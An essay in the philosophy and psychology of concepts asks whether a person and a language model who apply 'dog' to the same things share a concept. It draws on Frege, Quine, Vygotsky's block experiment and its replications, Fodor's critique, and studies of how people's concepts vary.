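# Whether Shared Reference Shows Shared Concepts in Language Models

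## Words, the objects they pick out, and concepts

Two users of a word agree in reference when they apply it to the same things. Suppose a person and a language model each go through the same three hundred photographs and say which show dogs, and their answers match on every one, including a wolf that both exclude and a hairless terrier that both include. For those photographs, "dog" picks out the same animals for both. A concept is whatever a thinker uses to classify things and to reason about them as being of one kind. Philosophers and psychologists have found reasons to doubt that agreement about the animals is enough to show that the model has the concept the person expresses by "dog". Most of these reasons are older than language models, and some of the best come from astronomy and the study of small children.

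### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. It splits a passage into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and uses these lists to compute a probability for every piece that might come next. Training changes the adjustable numbers, over an enormous body of writing, so that the piece that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers usually train the network further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it responds to questions and follows instructions. Some models also take images. An extra component turns patches of a picture into similar lists of numbers, and the network processes these together with the question about the picture.

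An experimenter can test what an image model counts as a dog by showing it photographs and comparing its answers with a person's. A text-only model can't take photographs, so the experimenter has to ask it whether beagles, dingoes, jackals and prairie dogs are dogs, or describe an animal without naming it and ask what it is. The answers give a list of what the model applies the word to, but everything on that list is a word or a description, and the model came to it through other words. Philosophers disagree about whether "dog" in such a model's output refers to the animals at all. Part of the dispute concerns deference, a speaker's reliance on other speakers to settle what a word applies to.

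The extension of a general word is the full set of objects it applies to, so the extension of "dog" includes every dog. With either sort of model, the experimenter has only a sample of the extension, and three hundred photographs or questions cover very little of it.

### Sense, reference and extension

The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic argument for distinguishing what a word means from what it picks out. His example, in an 1892 essay, was the planet Venus, which people called "the evening star" when it shone in the west after sunset and "the morning star" when it shone in the east before dawn. If the meaning of a name were just the object it names, "the morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star", but it was a discovery. Frege concluded that a name has not only a reference but also a sense, which is the way the name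 presents its object.

The lecture notes *Frege's theory of sense* turn this idea into a test. Two sentences differ in "cognitive significance" if a rational person who understands both could take some attitude, such as belief, towards one but not the other. The sentences need not be identity statements. For example, someone might believe that she was looking at the morning star yesterday without believing that she was looking at the evening star.

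The test needs a single thinker who understands both sentences and could believe one without believing the other. It doesn't apply to a person and a model who both say "dog", because they are two thinkers using the same word. Frege noticed this kind of case in a footnote about the name "Aristotle". One speaker may take its sense to be "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", another "the teacher of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira". Both are talking about the same man. Frege thought everyday speech could tolerate such differences as long as the reference stayed the same, but he wanted them kept out of a rigorous science.

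Names are the easy case because each stands for one thing. A general term names nothing, but is true of one entity, many, or none. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) draws the parallel distinction for general terms, between a term's meaning and its extension, which is the class of all entities the term is true of. His example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". Terms with the same extension are coextensive, and finding out that these two are takes studying animals as well as knowing English. If they are coextensive, swapping one for the other in a plain statement about which animals have which organs will keep a true statement true. In "Ann has just learned that eels are creatures with a heart", the swap may produce a falsehood, because Ann may already have known that eels have kidneys.

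Quine was right to write "perhaps". Vertebrates have both organs, but insects have a heart and remove waste through fine tubules that biologists do not ordinarily count as kidneys. The phrases "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle", by contrast, necessarily pick out the same triangles. Still, one phrase is about sides and the other about angles, and a schoolchild can know that a triangle has equal sides before learning anything about its angles.

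None of this persuaded Quine that meanings are a further kind of object. He complained that even if meanings exist, it is not clear "when we have two and when we have one". He expected that any standard for sameness of meaning would owe little to talk of meanings as entities, and he looked for the facts behind synonymy in how people use language. In the case of the photographs, someone who says that the person and the model mean different things by "dog" therefore has to point to a difference in something other than meanings, presumably in what each of them does with the word.

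### Vygotsky: meaning and object relatedness

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky applied a similar distinction to children. In the fifth chapter of *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he separates a word's meaning from its "object relatedness", its function of indicating objects, and credits the idea to the linguistics of his day, in particular to Peterson and R. Shor. One meaning can go with many objects, and one object can go with several meanings, as when a speaker calls Napoleon "the victor at Jena" or "the vanquished at Waterloo". Vygotsky gives no source for these two descriptions, but the German philosopher Edmund Husserl had used them some thirty years earlier to make the same point about names. Vygotsky may have taken them from Husserl directly or found them in the linguists he was reading.

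His other illustration is a pair of Russian words for the moon, *luna* and *mesiats*. In *Thinking and Speech*, Vygotsky argues that each word designates the moon in its own way, which the word's history explains. He connects *luna* with a Latin word for "capricious" or "inconstant", so that a speaker who uses it "obviously" wants to single out the moon's changing shape. He connects *mesiats* with measuring, and so with using the moon's phases to keep time.

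Vygotsky's history of *luna* is doubtful, since linguists now generally trace the word to an old root for light. A more serious difficulty is his own later observation that speakers forget the image from which a word grew. *Chernila*, the Russian for ink, began as a name for something black, yet Russians speak of red or green *chernila*. Likewise, a Russian who says *luna* today need not have inconstancy in mind. The two words for the moon illustrate how speakers could indicate one object through different meanings, but etymology is poor evidence that any living speaker does so.

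Vygotsky defined the meaning of a word as the way a speaker generalises when thinking of the objects the word indicates. He held that a young child's words match an adult's in object relatedness but differ in meaning. A mother and child talking about the dog think of the same animal, which is enough for them to understand each other, but they arrive at it by different intellectual operations. Meaning in this sense differs from Frege's sense, which any number of people can grasp and which stays the same when one of them grows up. Vygotsky's meaning develops within a single person, so a word can keep its objects from age three to thirteen while its meaning changes.

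In some cases, the difference between a child's way of grouping objects and an adult's is obvious. *Thinking and Speech* describes a child who said *kva* for a duck on a pond, then for any liquid, including the milk in his bottle, then for a coin with an eagle on it, and then for round things that looked like coins. Each new object had something in common with an earlier one, but there was no single feature that all of them shared. An adult who tested this child only on ducks on ponds would have recorded perfect agreement. Other groupings are much harder to detect because they contain exactly the objects an adult would include. Vygotsky called these pseudoconcepts, and he expected the difference to appear in what the child goes on to do with the word.

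Azeri (2014), writing on Vygotsky, connects reference and meaning more closely. *"Word-Meaning" and the Conceptual Determination of Meaning and Reference* stresses that the reference of a child's early words is unstable. At first it depends on the situation in which child and adult are talking, and it settles only once the child forms concepts. If reference depends on meaning this much, steady agreement over a wide range of objects is itself some evidence of a shared way of generalising. But Vygotsky's pseudoconcepts are supposed to be cases of such agreement without a shared way of generalising, and experiments are needed to find out how far the agreement can go in those cases.

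### Three standards for sharing a concept

Whether the person and the model share a concept depends also on what sharing one takes, and here there are three standards in play.

The simplest standard is sameness of extension, by which two thinkers share a concept if they apply it to exactly the same objects. An experimenter can partly check this with sorting tasks like the one with the photographs. The standard treats "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as expressing one concept if every creature with either organ has both. A defender can tighten the standard by counting possible objects as well as actual ones, which separates the pair because an animal could have a heart and no kidney. The tighter standard still doesn't separate "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle", since they apply to the same possible objects.

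A second standard is sameness of cognitive role, the part that a concept plays in a thinker's classifying, inferring, explaining and revising. It distinguishes the two triangle concepts, since a person can draw a conclusion about the sides without drawing one about the angles. It also extends the idea behind the test in *Frege's theory of sense* to two thinkers, by comparing what each concludes from "that is a dog" and which beliefs each would give up if that turned out to be false. The comparison needs a limit, because a vet infers far more from "dog" than a six-year-old does, and if every inference counted, hardly any two people would share a concept. Anyone who applies the standard therefore has to choose which parts of the role matter, and Quine's complaint about counting meanings applies again to that choice.

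On the remaining standard, two speakers share a concept if they take part in the same public practice with a word. They learned the word from the same community, use it to talk with its members, and accept that those members can correct them. Azeri similarly describes concepts as public from the outset and ties them to the activity of a whole society. He argues that where people sort colours by their significance for farming or hunting, a word like "green" will not convey what it conveys to people who sort them by the spectrum. A speaker with a poor grasp of a word can easily meet the practice standard. A language model's training text comes out of human practice and its users correct it, but it is disputed whether producing text in this way amounts to taking part.

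The standards can conflict. Philosophers use the made-up word "cordate" for a creature with a heart. Suppose a biology teacher introduces it with diagrams of a trout, a frog, a hen and a horse, and a pupil wrongly gathers that it means a creature with a kidney. The class studies only vertebrates, which have both organs, so the pupil classifies every animal as the teacher does. If only vertebrates are in question, the two apply "cordate" to the same extension and by that standard share a concept. By the standard of cognitive role they have different concepts, because they draw different inferences. From "it is a cordate" the teacher infers that something pumps the animal's blood, and the pupil infers that something filters it. If a vet reported that a cat had lost both kidneys, only the pupil would hesitate to go on calling it a cordate. But the pupil learned the word from the teacher, uses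 it to answer the teacher's questions, and would accept the teacher's correction at once. By the practice standard, then, the pupil shares the teacher's concept but understands it badly.

Next term the class turns to insects. The teacher calls a beetle a cordate and the pupil disagrees, so they no longer agree even on the word's extension, though both still belong to the same practice of using it. A student in another country has never heard of "cordate" but has learned a different word for creatures with a heart. This student agrees with the teacher about the trout, the beetle and what follows from having a heart. If sharing a concept means belonging to the same practice of using a word, the pupil still shares the teacher's concept and the student abroad does not.

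## The block experiment: children who choose the right objects without the concept

Vygotsky's claim that a child can agree with adults about which objects a word applies to and still generalise differently rests largely on an experiment with wooden blocks and nonsense words. No child has heard an adult use the words, so each child has to work out what they apply to. Vygotsky's colleague Leonid Sakharov developed the method in Moscow and described it in a talk on 1 January 1928, a few months before his death. The printed version, *Methods for investigating concepts* (Sakharov, 1930), also explains which earlier method he wanted to improve on.

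### Ach's method and its reversal

The German psychologist Narziss Ach devised the earlier method. He used 48 cardboard figures, one for every combination of four colours, three shapes, two sizes and two weights. Large heavy figures were "gazun", large light ones "ras", small heavy ones "taro" and small light ones "fal". Each session began with practice, in which the child lifted the figures one by one and read aloud the word on each figure's label. The child did this several times, with the figures in different arrangements. Ach set the task only after he had removed the labels. The child then had to put aside every figure that had been labelled "gazun". If the child got it wrong, Ach said so without pointing to the mistake. At the end he asked questions such as how a gazun differs from a ras.

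Ach wanted to show that repeatedly pairing words with things doesn't produce a concept by itself, and that a person also needs a task that calls for one. Sakharov tried Ach's procedure in 1927 on fifteen children aged 6 to 17, five of whom had intellectual disabilities. During practice every child lifted the objects and read the words, so Sakharov couldn't observe how each child understood the words, which was what he most wanted to see.

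He and Vygotsky therefore reversed Ach's order, in which the words came before the task. In their version the child has the task and all the blocks from the start, and the experimenter reveals the words one at a time. The child sorts again after each new word, so the experimenter can see what difference the word made. The two researchers also gave up the symmetry of Ach's set, which had let children find some figures by elimination. A child who had already removed all the ras could take the remaining large figures as gazuns without checking their weight.

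### The blocks, the words and the task

Sakharov spoke of 20 to 30 wooden figures. The set that later became standard has 22, and a Chicago company began making it around 1937. Towsey and Macdonald (2009), in *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs*, describe the blocks as having five colours, six shapes (triangle, square, circle, hexagon, semicircle and trapezoid), two heights and two sizes, where size means how wide the block is. Each block has one of four nonsense words on its underside. Colour and shape have nothing to do with which word it is. The word depends only on height and size:

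| Word in the 22-block set | Sakharov's original word | Rule | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| lag | mup | tall and large | 5 |
| bik | rots | short and large | 6 |
| mur | dek | tall and small | 5 |
| cev | bat | short and small | 6 |

The rules are hard to find because colour and shape catch the eye first, and because no everyday word means "tall and small".

In Sakharov's procedure, the experimenter sets the blocks out in no particular order on a board divided into fields. He turns one over and has the child read the word underneath, for example "mur". He explains that the blocks are toys from a foreign country, where children call this one a mur, and that there are more murs on the board. The child has to find them all and move them to a separate field without looking at the words underneath, and wins a sweet or a pencil if the group is right. Afterwards, the experimenter asks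 why the child chose those blocks.

He then turns over a block that shows a mistake, either one she took that has another name or a mur she left behind. This block stays in view with its name showing, so the child has two named blocks to go on at the next attempt, then three, and so on. The game ends when she collects all the murs and can explain what a mur is. Sakharov put the chosen blocks back after each attempt. Later experimenters left the other chosen blocks in place to see what the child did with them.

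### Heaps, complexes and concepts

The results appeared in *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, the fifth chapter of *Thinking and Speech*. Vygotsky divided the children's groupings into stages, which he presented as a simplification of how children actually develop. Young children begin with heaps, which are unstable groups based on the child's impressions of the blocks. A child may pick blocks by trial and error, or take the ones that happen to lie together.

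At the next stage, the child forms complexes, which are groups based on real likenesses or connections between the objects. There is still no single principle that every member has to satisfy. Vygotsky compared a complex to a surname. A person is a Smith because of how they are related to other Smiths, and there doesn't have to be a feature that all Smiths share. He distinguished five kinds of complex.

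In an associative complex, each object has some link with a central one, but the link varies. If the sample is a yellow triangle, a child might add a red triangle for its shape and a yellow circle for its colour. Vygotsky saw the same pattern in a published record of a toddler's speech. Over about six months, the toddler used "vau-vau" for a porcelain figure of a girl, a dog, a picture of his grandparents, a toy horse, a wall clock, a shirt button and a bath thermometer, among other things.

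In a collection, the child groups objects that differ from one another and complete a set. The child may choose one block of each colour, much as a cup, a saucer and a spoon go together at the table.

In a chain, each new object only has to resemble an earlier one. One child given a yellow triangle first chose blocks with corners. One of these was blue, so the child then chose other blue blocks, including round ones, and then round blocks of any colour. The last block in a chain may have nothing in common with the first.

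In a diffuse complex, the child groups objects by one feature, but so loosely that the feature gradually changes. A child who starts with the yellow triangle adds a trapezoid, because its sharp angles remind them of a triangle, then a square, a hexagon and finally a circle. The fifth kind of complex is the pseudoconcept, which contains the same objects as a concept.

A child who thinks in complexes connects objects but abstracts very little from them. Vygotsky therefore described a second line of development, which starts early and runs alongside the complexes. In a potential concept, the child singles out one feature, such as shape, and keeps attending to it while ignoring others, such as colour. This may be only a habit. Vygotsky accepted that animals have something similar, and cited experiments in which chickens responded to one colour or form.

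For Vygotsky, a true concept arises when a thinker abstracts several features, recombines them and uses the result to interpret new things. Someone who has worked out what a mur is has separated height from width, combined "tall" with "small", and can say which of four candles is the mur. Vygotsky thought that people become able to do this only in adolescence, and that they do it by using words to direct their own attention. Even adolescents in his experiments sometimes used a new word correctly but could define it only by listing blocks.

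### The pseudoconcept

Suppose a child receives a yellow triangle as the sample and collects all the other triangles in the set. Someone who had the concept of a triangle and guessed that the word meant "triangle" would choose the same blocks. But Vygotsky thought the child had usually formed an associative complex that happened to include only the triangles. He wrote, "Externally, we see a concept – internally a complex." Each block the child added looked like the sample, but she never formed the general idea that a block qualifies by being a triangle.

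A potential concept could also produce this group, if the child had got into the habit of attending to shape. The child could therefore end up with the same triangles by noticing one likeness after another, by habit, or by applying a principle. The group matches the extension of "triangle" within the set, but "mur" has a different extension, so in the experiment the child agrees with an adult who is making the same wrong guess about the word.

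Children usually apply ordinary words to the same things adults do, and so apply them correctly. Vygotsky explained this by how children learn to speak. A child learns which animals to call dogs by hearing adults use the word, so she doesn't have to form the group herself. A language model likewise learns from text in which people have already applied the words. Adults can pass on the group but not their way of thinking about it, so the child connects its members in whatever way she can. Her own ways of grouping become visible only in the experiment, where nobody has chosen the groups for her.

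For this reason Vygotsky considered the pseudoconcept the most common complex in the everyday life of a preschool child. He also thought it made the later move to concepts possible. By talking with adults, the child gradually adopts their way of thinking, and because the objects stay the same, she never notices the change.

This would explain the agreement well if the child thinks in complexes, but the chapter offers little data to show that she does. It reports that more than 300 children, adolescents and adults took part, along with some patients with disorders of intellect or speech. It doesn't give the number of people at each age, how many formed pseudoconcepts, or what those who collected the triangles did afterwards. Vygotsky writes that the research "indicates" that the child had no abstract idea of a triangle, without elaborating. *Intellectual Development of Elementary Schoolchildren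 and Their Performance on the Vygotsky—Sakharov Method* (Vucicevic and Shumakova, 2020) reports that the original records are lost. Later researchers have therefore had to run the experiment again.

### The correction test

An experimenter can tell a pseudoconcept from a concept by correcting one block and watching what the child does with the others. The chapter doesn't describe this test. Towsey and Macdonald cite it from a note in an English edition of Vygotsky's book. The note draws on work by Eugenia Hanfmann and Jacob Kasanin, who adapted the experiment in the United States.

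The 22-block set contains five triangles: two cevs, one mur, one lag and one bik. Suppose the sample is the triangular mur, and two people, Anna and Ben, each put the other four triangles with it. When the experimenter asks why, both say that these blocks are triangles. So far they agree in both their choices and their reasons. The experimenter then turns over the green triangle, and the word underneath is "lag", so the block doesn't belong with the sample.

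Anna says, "Oh, so it isn't shape", and takes all four triangles away from the sample. She had thought "mur" meant "triangle", but the green block is a triangle and not a mur, so she no longer has a reason to keep the other three. Ben removes only the green triangle. If the experimenter asks whether the others are still murs, he says yes, because they are triangles. It doesn't trouble him that the green block was a triangle too, because he treats it as a single mistake rather than as evidence about the other triangles.

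Anna and Ben differ in which blocks they remove and how they answer a question, both of which the experimenter can observe. The correction test is therefore a test of behaviour. The pseudoconcept shows that people can choose the same objects without having the same concept, but other behaviour can still reveal the difference. In the terms of the previous section, Anna and Ben pick out the same extension, and the test exposes a difference in cognitive role.

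The result can still be misread. A thoughtful person might remove only the green block because she now suspects that murs are triangles of any colour except green, which fits everything she has seen. The experimenter has to ask her about her guess and then turn over another triangle, such as the white one, which is a bik. A person who is testing guesses will then have to change hers again, whereas Ben will go on removing blocks one by one.

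Clearing away the whole group can also mislead an observer. One 11-year-old whom Towsey and Macdonald observed had put triangles with the triangular mur, and chose to turn over the green one. When the researcher prompted her, she quickly moved all the remaining triangles from the mur group to the lag. She was still sorting by shape and had changed only which word went with triangles, even though the sample mur was still a triangle. An observer who only counted the blocks she removed might have credited her with dropping the idea of shape.

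The test also needs a mistake to correct. If a child agrees with adults about every dog, there is no wrongly included animal to show her. The experimenter can instead see whether the child can repeat her sorting, as a case from the same study shows. An 8-year-old girl had arranged the blocks in a way that seemed to combine height and width. She described the lags as "big", the biks as "almost the same size as each other", and the murs and the cevs each as "all the same size". When she tried to sort the blocks again, the groups came out mixed. She had chosen the right objects the first time, since her groups matched the hidden words, but she had no stable principle for putting them together.

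### What happened when researchers repeated the experiment

Towsey and Macdonald ran their study in Johannesburg in 2007 with 60 people: ten each aged 3, 5, 8, 11 and 15, and ten adults aged 24 to 76. They filmed every session and asked people to talk aloud while sorting. Each person received up to 12 points for how they understood the task, up to 12 for their reasoning, and up to 12 for their reaction to wrongly placed blocks. A separate exercise tested transfer. People had to describe what the blocks in each group had in common, and then say which of four glasses, and which of four candles, was the cev, the bik, the mur and the lag. As percentages of the maximum, the groups scored as follows:

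| Age group | Sorting the blocks | Transfer exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 31.9% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 46.9% | 58.1% |
| 11 | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| 15 | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| Adults | 95.6% | 87.5% |

Sorting scores rose most between ages 11 and 15, by about 25 points. The researchers took this to confirm Vygotsky's claim that true concepts become possible only in adolescence. But these two age groups are four years apart, while the younger groups are only two or three years apart. Per year, scores rose by about 8 points between ages 3 and 5, about 5 between 5 and 11, and a little over 6 between 11 and 15. This pattern fits steady improvement through childhood at least as well as a turning point at 12.

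The individual sessions are better evidence for Vygotsky than the averages. A 5-year-old insisted that two round murs belonged with the cevs "because they are circles", even though five of the six cevs already had their names showing and only one of them was a circle. The adults dropped an idea as soon as they saw it wouldn't work for all four groups, and the researchers found no pseudoconcepts among them. Only one of the ten 11-year-olds worked out the rule that combines height and width, and that child changed approach fourteen times first.

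Towsey and Macdonald remark that a less privileged group might well have done worse, since the children came from private schools in rich suburbs and the adults worked for a financial company where they needed mathematics. They also warn that a child can do well with the glasses and candles without having the concept, because colour and shape, the two features that distract people when they sort the blocks, play no part in that task.

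They also use the word "pseudoconcept" very broadly. They found pseudoconceptual reasoning inside heaps, collections and chains, and their examples include a 3-year-old who took an orange circle away from two blue ones because "it's not the same". That group is nothing like the extension of "circle". The only cases relevant to what agreement in reference shows are those in which a child chooses exactly the objects that someone with the concept would choose. Their scores don't show how often this happened.

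A larger study gave Vygotsky less support. Vucicevic and Shumakova tested 197 pupils in the first and third classes of two Moscow schools and based their main analysis on 143 of them, 83 aged 7 and 60 aged 9. By the end, 15 of the 7-year-olds (18.1%) and 19 of the 9-year-olds (31.7%) had grasped how the blocks were grouped, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers could not recognise Vygotsky's stages in many of the other answers. The collection was the only complex they saw at all clearly, and it did not quite match his description. Seven children ignored the instructions and built pictures with the blocks.

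Their procedure differed from his. They used 36 blocks, and the child chose one block at a time, gave a reason and learned at once whether the choice was right. A child who is told this after every block never builds a whole group from one idea, so the experimenter has no group to correct. The study therefore can't show how many of these children would have behaved like Anna and how many like Ben, but it does show that the stages researchers find depend on how they run the game.

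Vucicevic and Shumakova also doubt that the children used the words as Vygotsky supposed. Most of the children (125 of 143) paid little attention to the nonsense words, and many could not remember any of them afterwards. They were looking for the principle behind four groups and used the words only to tell the groups apart. Some first-graders said that any block could join a group if somebody wrote the right word on it, which is reasonable, since in the game a mur is just a block with "mur" written underneath. If most children sort the blocks without relying on the words, we can learn less from the experiment than Vygotsky hoped about how words help to form concepts. We can still use it to test whether two people who choose the same blocks are following the same principle.

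Many of the children who did well explained the groups by "size". Further questioning showed that some meant only height, others only width, and others both together, which is the actual rule. An experimenter who had accepted "size" as the answer would have counted all of them as having the same concept.

### Fodor's critique

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked Vygotsky's account in the journal *Cognition* in 1972, partly over the kind of concept that the experiment tests. "Mur" is defined by two visible features, and few everyday concepts are like that. Nobody has produced a list of visible features that all dogs and only dogs have, and an adult doesn't need one to have the concept of a dog. A child's trouble with murs may therefore be weak evidence of how she thinks of dogs.

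Vygotsky had considered a related worry, that in real life no child is free to form groups as she likes. He answered that adult speech hides the child's own way of generalising without changing it. The block experiment can't support this assumption, because it leaves out ordinary words. To find out whether a child's "dog" is a pseudoconcept, we would have to test her with dogs. Fodor's objection doesn't affect the difference between Anna and Ben, but it does mean we can't infer from Ben's "mur" that a 4-year-old's "dog" is a pseudoconcept.

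Fodor also thought that Vygotsky's account made it hard to understand how children and adults communicate so well when their concepts are so different in kind. Vygotsky's answer is that children get a word's extension ready-made from adults. This works for animals that adults have already named in front of the child, but less well for new ones. A 4-year-old who sees her first greyhound will probably call it a dog, although nobody has told her to. If she only has a complex, it must extend to new animals much as the adult's concept does, whereas complexes in the experiment tended to spread to all sorts of objects. Defenders of Vygotsky can reply that dogs resemble one another enough to prevent this, and that adults correct the child's mistakes. Both replies are plausible, but then the child's success with new animals has to come from their resemblance and from other people's corrections, and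 the account needs evidence that she has no principle of her own.

Fodor proposed instead that children have much the same kinds of mental operations as adults, but can use them only on certain subjects. As they grow up, they become able to apply them more widely. On this view, a child may fail with the blocks because she can't yet apply her abilities to an arbitrary game. This fits the behaviour of the youngest children in Johannesburg quite well, since the 3-year-olds ignored the instructions and built towers.

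If a child in the correction test drops the whole group and says why, that is good evidence that she was applying a principle. If she removes only the one block, she may have had no principle, but she may also have lost track of the game or not seen that one block's name has consequences for the other blocks. Repeating the test with things the child knows well would help separate these explanations.

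### The late age for true concepts

The evidence that children form true concepts only at about 12 was always weak. Vygotsky relied partly on Rimat, who used Ach's method with schoolchildren and put the limit at that age. Sakharov reports that Rimat had found Ach's original procedure too easy for children of 10 and 11, and had made it harder so that it would separate the brightest from the average. The limit of 12 came from a written group test developed from this harder version. Ach had tested four young children with the original procedure. The 7-year-old and the 8-year-old learned to choose the right figures and also began to name both of the features that defined the word.

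Later findings vary just as much. Vucicevic and Shumakova cite an English study, done about 35 years after Vygotsky's, in which some children of about eight and a half used concepts while some of about eleven and a half still formed heaps. In their own study, they separately examined the eight 9-year-olds who scored highest on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with patterns. All eight found the principle behind the blocks, and the researchers judged that five were using concepts in Vygotsky's sense.

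Experiments with familiar things point to an even earlier age. In a 1986 study, Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman told 4-year-olds how a tropical fish and a dolphin breathe. They then showed the children a shark that looked more like the dolphin and called it a fish. In problems like this one, the children more often than not relied on the shared name and inferred that the new animal was like the other fish. A child who used "fish" only for animals that look alike in various ways should have gone by appearance.

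Vygotsky could reply that a 4-year-old who reasons this way about fish still can't deliberately form a new concept, define it and apply it to new material. Children may well be unable to build a concept from scratch in an unfamiliar game until late childhood or adolescence, but it doesn't follow that younger children have no concepts behind the ordinary words they share with adults.

### "Primitive" peoples

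Vygotsky also claimed support from anthropology. He adopted the idea, common at the time, that "primitive" peoples, young children and people with schizophrenia think in a similar, less developed way. His main example was the Bororo of Brazil, who reportedly said they were red parrots. Vygotsky argued that they used the parrot's name as a family name for a complex that included both the birds and themselves, and so were not claiming to be birds.

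This part of the chapter has not held up. Vygotsky never met any Bororo or gave them blocks to sort, and he knew their statement that they are parrots only from a French philosopher's discussion of a German traveller's report. The anthropologist Christopher Crocker, who later did fieldwork among the Bororo, understood it as a figure of speech that men use to comment ironically on their own social position. On his reading, people can say it and still have ordinary concepts of men and parrots.

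The block experiment does not depend on the Bororo example. But Vygotsky had used the Bororo as evidence that complexes also appear in what people do and say outside the laboratory, and without that evidence his case depends more heavily on the blocks. His mistake was to take one strange sentence as a sign of a different kind of thinking without asking what else the speakers would infer from it. The correction test avoids this mistake by checking what else a person infers after sorting the blocks.

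### Adults

Adults don't always sort the blocks by principle either. *The Vygotsky–Sakharov Method for Concept Learning. Approbation in a Healthy Sample* (Petukhova and Kovyazina, 2021) reports that 74% of 150 healthy people aged 18 to 45 solved the task. Heap-like responses appeared in 24% of the participants, collections in 18% and diffuse complexes in 12%, both among people who solved the task and among those who didn't. By contrast, the adults in Johannesburg showed no sign of pseudoconcepts, perhaps partly because they were an unusual group of ten people used to judging financial risk.

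Vygotsky acknowledged that adults often think in complexes and that their everyday concepts frequently "fail to rise higher than the level of the pseudoconcept". He wrote that older ways of thinking survive beneath newer ones, like layers of rock from different ages.

This admission weakens his contrast between child and adult. If adults often get by with pseudoconcepts, a mother and child who talk about the dog may be thinking of it in much the same way. Two adults who agree about every dog might also think of dogs differently, if one has a principle and the other relies only on resemblances. An experimenter would have to test each person, because age wouldn't show which way they think.

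## Adults who use the same word with different concepts

If two adults can agree on which animals are dogs and still think of dogs differently, anyone who compares a language model with people needs to know how far people's concepts match. It would be unfair to fault a model for judging a penguin more similar to a whale than to a chicken if adults are split on the question. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, estimated how many different concepts people in the United States attach to a word such as "penguin", and how often two people have the same one.

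### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

The researchers recruited 1,799 people online for their first experiment. Half answered questions about ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale) and half about ten American politicians, including Abraham Lincoln and Joe Biden. Each participant had one target, such as "penguin". For each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals, the participant said which was more similar to a penguin. Participants answered every question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with their answer.

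People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't choosing at random. They agreed much less with one another. The paper reports an average reliability between people of 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and interprets this as meaning that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. That can't be quite right, because on a question with two possible answers, two random people agree about half the time if the group splits evenly and more often if it doesn't. The 33% must therefore measure something other than how often pairs of people agree, and the paper's estimates of the number of concepts are a better guide.

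In a second experiment, the researchers had 16 people list adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and drew up 105 features for each domain. Another 1,000 people then answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is a finch smart?" Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Most also agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting.

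### How to count concepts

Marti and colleagues used a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers about a word, and counted each group as one concept. The model balances keeping the number of groups small against having the members of each group answer alike. It works as if it placed people one at a time. Leaving their answers aside, people are more likely to join a large group than a small one, and the hundredth person has a one in a hundred chance of starting a new group. If her answers fit none of the existing groups, she can still be more likely to start a new one than to join any of them.

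The result depends on how alike the answers in a group have to be. The researchers set the expected agreement in their model between two members of a group at 88% of questions, which is how often participants gave the same answer when asked the same question twice in one sitting. This is a demanding standard for saying that two people share a concept of a penguin, especially since participants may have remembered their first answers.

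By this standard, each animal word had 5 to 13 concepts among the people tested, and each politician's name had 9 to 19. The answers about features gave similar numbers, 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.

To estimate how many concepts there are in the whole population, the researchers borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who catches many species only once can infer that others escaped the net. In its simplest form, the estimate is roughly

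S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of groups found, f₁ the number with one member and f₂ the number with two. Suppose 90 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two members. The formula adds 16/4, or four, to make 14. Marti and colleagues used a refined version and got between about 5 and 50 concepts per word. These totals are uncertain because they depend so heavily on the rarest groups.

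The chance that two random people belong to the same group is a more reliable figure, because it depends mostly on the common groups. It was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. The researchers conclude that most people we meet will have a measurably different concept from ours. This holds for all the politicians but not for every animal, since at 70% most pairs of people share a concept.

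Participants were largely unaware of these differences. They expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did, and their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above roughly 80%. Even people whose answer was rare tended to think they were in the majority. An experimenter who judges a model's answers by her own sense of what people would say is likely to make the same mistake. Averaging many people's answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average may not match any actual person's answers.

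### Typical cases and constructed ones

The participants in these experiments differed in what they thought about penguins, though they presumably used the word for the same birds. The experiments didn't ask them which birds were penguins, but as Simon Makin wrote in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, no one confuses penguins with albatrosses. In 1984, the psychologists Keil and Batterman had brought out differences in what a word applies to by making up cases that people rarely meet.

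A typical robber is a frightening stranger who takes things without permission. A child who judges by whether someone is frightening and an adult who judges by whether he had permission will both call him a robber. Mollica, Wade and Piantadosi (2017), in *A Rational Constructivist Account of the Characteristic-to-Defining Shift*, retell a story that Keil and Batterman used to distinguish these two ways of judging. A smelly, mean old man with a gun in his pocket takes a family's colour television, but the parents didn't want it any more and had told him he could have it. Adults are sure he is not a robber, whereas young children are willing to call him one.

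Other stories keep the word's defining features and remove the typical ones. For "grandpa", *Logical word learning* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2021) contrasts a nice old man who isn't related to the child with a parent's evil father. Children of about five and a half were more likely than children of nearly ten to accept characters like the nice old man. The older children were more likely to accept characters like the evil father, though some still made mistakes.

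A child and an adult can also use "uncle" for the same people but have different concepts of it. Mollica and colleagues quote a 1980s interview in which a six-year-old described an uncle as a man who is related to you, knew you as a baby, and sometimes builds houses or joins the army. This child could probably identify every uncle at a family party, but might still be puzzled to hear that a mother's two-year-old brother is an uncle.

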